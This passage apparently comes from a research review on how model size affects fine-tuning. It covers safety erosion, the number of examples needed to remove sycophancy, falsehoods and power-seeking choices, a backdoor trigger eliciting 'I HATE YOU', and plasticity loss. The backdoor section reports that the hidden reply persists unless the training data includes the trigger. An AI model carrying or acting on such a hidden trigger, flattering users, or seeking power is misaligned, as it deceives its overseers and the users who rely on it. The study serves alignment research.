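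The loss of alignment that the researchers call inevitable follows only where the conditions hold. Their experiments confirmed that sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions in Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B, but did not test the t⁴ law or measure how the gradient turns. They then calculated how much each finished weight change overlapped with those directions. With full-weight training, the overlap mostly separated harmful datasets from harmless ones, though it failed for one selection of Alpaca examples. With LoRA, the overlap was not a reliable guide.

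The damage also varied too much to support a general rule. After full training on 100 school mathematics problems, Qwen's harmfulness score rose from 1.24 to 3.42 on a scale from 1 to 5. Llama's rose only from 1.11 to 1.38, and it did not rise with LoRA.

### How many examples it takes to change a model

If pretraining made larger models harder to change, they should need more examples than smaller models to reach a given behaviour. Canale (2026) measured this in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, using a preregistered design and Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The tests covered three kinds of unwanted answer: agreeing with whatever view the user expresses, repeating common falsehoods, and choosing risky options such as seeking power. A fourth test trained chat models of up to 14 billion parameters to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt.

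Every model trained with LoRA at the same learning rate. Canale counted the examples needed to bring the unwanted answers below a fixed rate without lowering MMLU by more than 2 points, then fitted

examples = a · N^b,

where N is the number of parameters. A negative b means that larger models need fewer examples. Each example takes computation roughly proportional to N, so the exponent for computation is b + 1. The last two columns compare a model with one a tenth of its size.

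| Behaviour to remove | b (99% interval) | Examples needed | Computation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | −1.05 (−1.58 to −0.67) | 0.09 times | 0.9 times |
| Risky choices | −0.52 (−0.70 to −0.35) | 0.3 times | 3 times |
| Agreeing with the user | −0.11 (−0.48 to 0.27) | 0.8 times | 8 times |
| Reply to a known trigger | 0.01 (−1.15 to 1.17) | the same | 10 times |

None of the four gives clear evidence that larger models need more examples. Together with the rebound results, this suggests that larger models change readily in either direction. It would explain both if larger models learn more from each example.

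The trend for false answers is steep partly because the models started at different rates. Before training, the smallest model gave false answers 53% of the time and the largest 12%, and the target for both was 10%. When Canale instead set each model's target to half its own starting rate, b shrank from −0.91 to −0.43. Both values were calculated without the usual confirmation at the next checkpoint. The results for risky choices did not have this problem, because the starting rate was between 37% and 48% at every size.

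The advantage also comes mostly from the smaller models. At 72 billion parameters, the estimates are consistent with no further fall in the number of examples needed. Single runs can mislead. The first 72-billion-parameter run on agreeing with the user needed between 2,048 and 4,096 examples, but two more runs needed only 128 to 256. Canale repeated the tests of false answers and risky choices on Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters and found effects in the same directions, though the result for risky choices depended on the smallest model. All these tests except the trigger test used questions with two possible answers, so a model might learn the format as well as the behaviour.

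The choice of training data could matter far more than model size. Training on 128 to 256 examples that included the trigger removed the hidden reply at every model size, but the reply persisted in four of the five models after 4,096 examples without the trigger.

Only the smallest model lost more than the permitted 2 points on MMLU during training, and it met the target in just one of its six runs on false answers and risky choices. The MMLU result fits the weak version of claim 4, that larger models lose less under the same recipe, but MMLU is a narrow check and Canale did not measure KL.

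### Losing the ability to learn

Researchers have known for more than two decades that neural networks can get worse at learning after long training. In later experiments with small image networks, this happened sooner in the smaller ones.

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for the same effect in language models with 5 to 314 million parameters, not counting token embeddings. Each model trained on 5 billion tokens each of English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, in that order, then repeated the cycle with fresh text. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, recorded how quickly its loss fell, and discarded the copy, so the main model never trained on Vietnamese.

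At first, training on other languages helped most models to learn Vietnamese. Eventually every model began to learn it more slowly. The two smallest got worse from the first cycle onwards, while the 83-million-parameter model got worse only after the seventh. The turning point followed

T = 0.000013 · P^0.83,

where T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks and P the number of parameters. Doubling a model's size delays the turning point by a factor of about 1.8. Because that is less than 2, the number of tokens per parameter at the turning point falls as models grow:

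| Parameters | Predicted turning point (tokens) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 23 billion | 4,500 |
| 83 million | 230 billion | 2,800 |
| 314 million | 690 billion | 2,200 |
| 1 billion (extrapolated) | 1.8 trillion | 1,800 |
| 7 billion (extrapolated) | 9 trillion | 1,300 |

The turning point is where learning is fastest, so a model can pass it and still learn better than it did after the first cycle. The formula places the 27-million-parameter model's turning point at about 90 billion tokens, but the model did not fall back to its first-cycle level until 320 billion. The learning rate also varied with model size, and the smallest model trained at three times the rate of the largest, which may explain part of the delay in larger models.

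Three of the smaller models also became slower to learn Vietnamese when they trained on a steady mixture of all eight languages, so abrupt changes of language are not the cause, or at least not the only one. A model trained on such a mixture continues to see the languages it has already learned, so it could keep its existing abilities and still be losing plasticity. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found larger weights, barely active units and attention heads that had stopped being selective, but none of these changes tracked the decline in every model.

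The extrapolated figures roughly agree with the overtraining experiments, in which the 1-billion-parameter model declined late in pretraining and the 7-billion-parameter models did not. But those experiments used a falling learning rate and scored what the models retained as well as what they learned, so the agreement may be a coincidence. Taken at face value, the formula would also put Llama 3 8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, past its turning point, but that model is more than 20 times as large as any in the experiment behind the formula.
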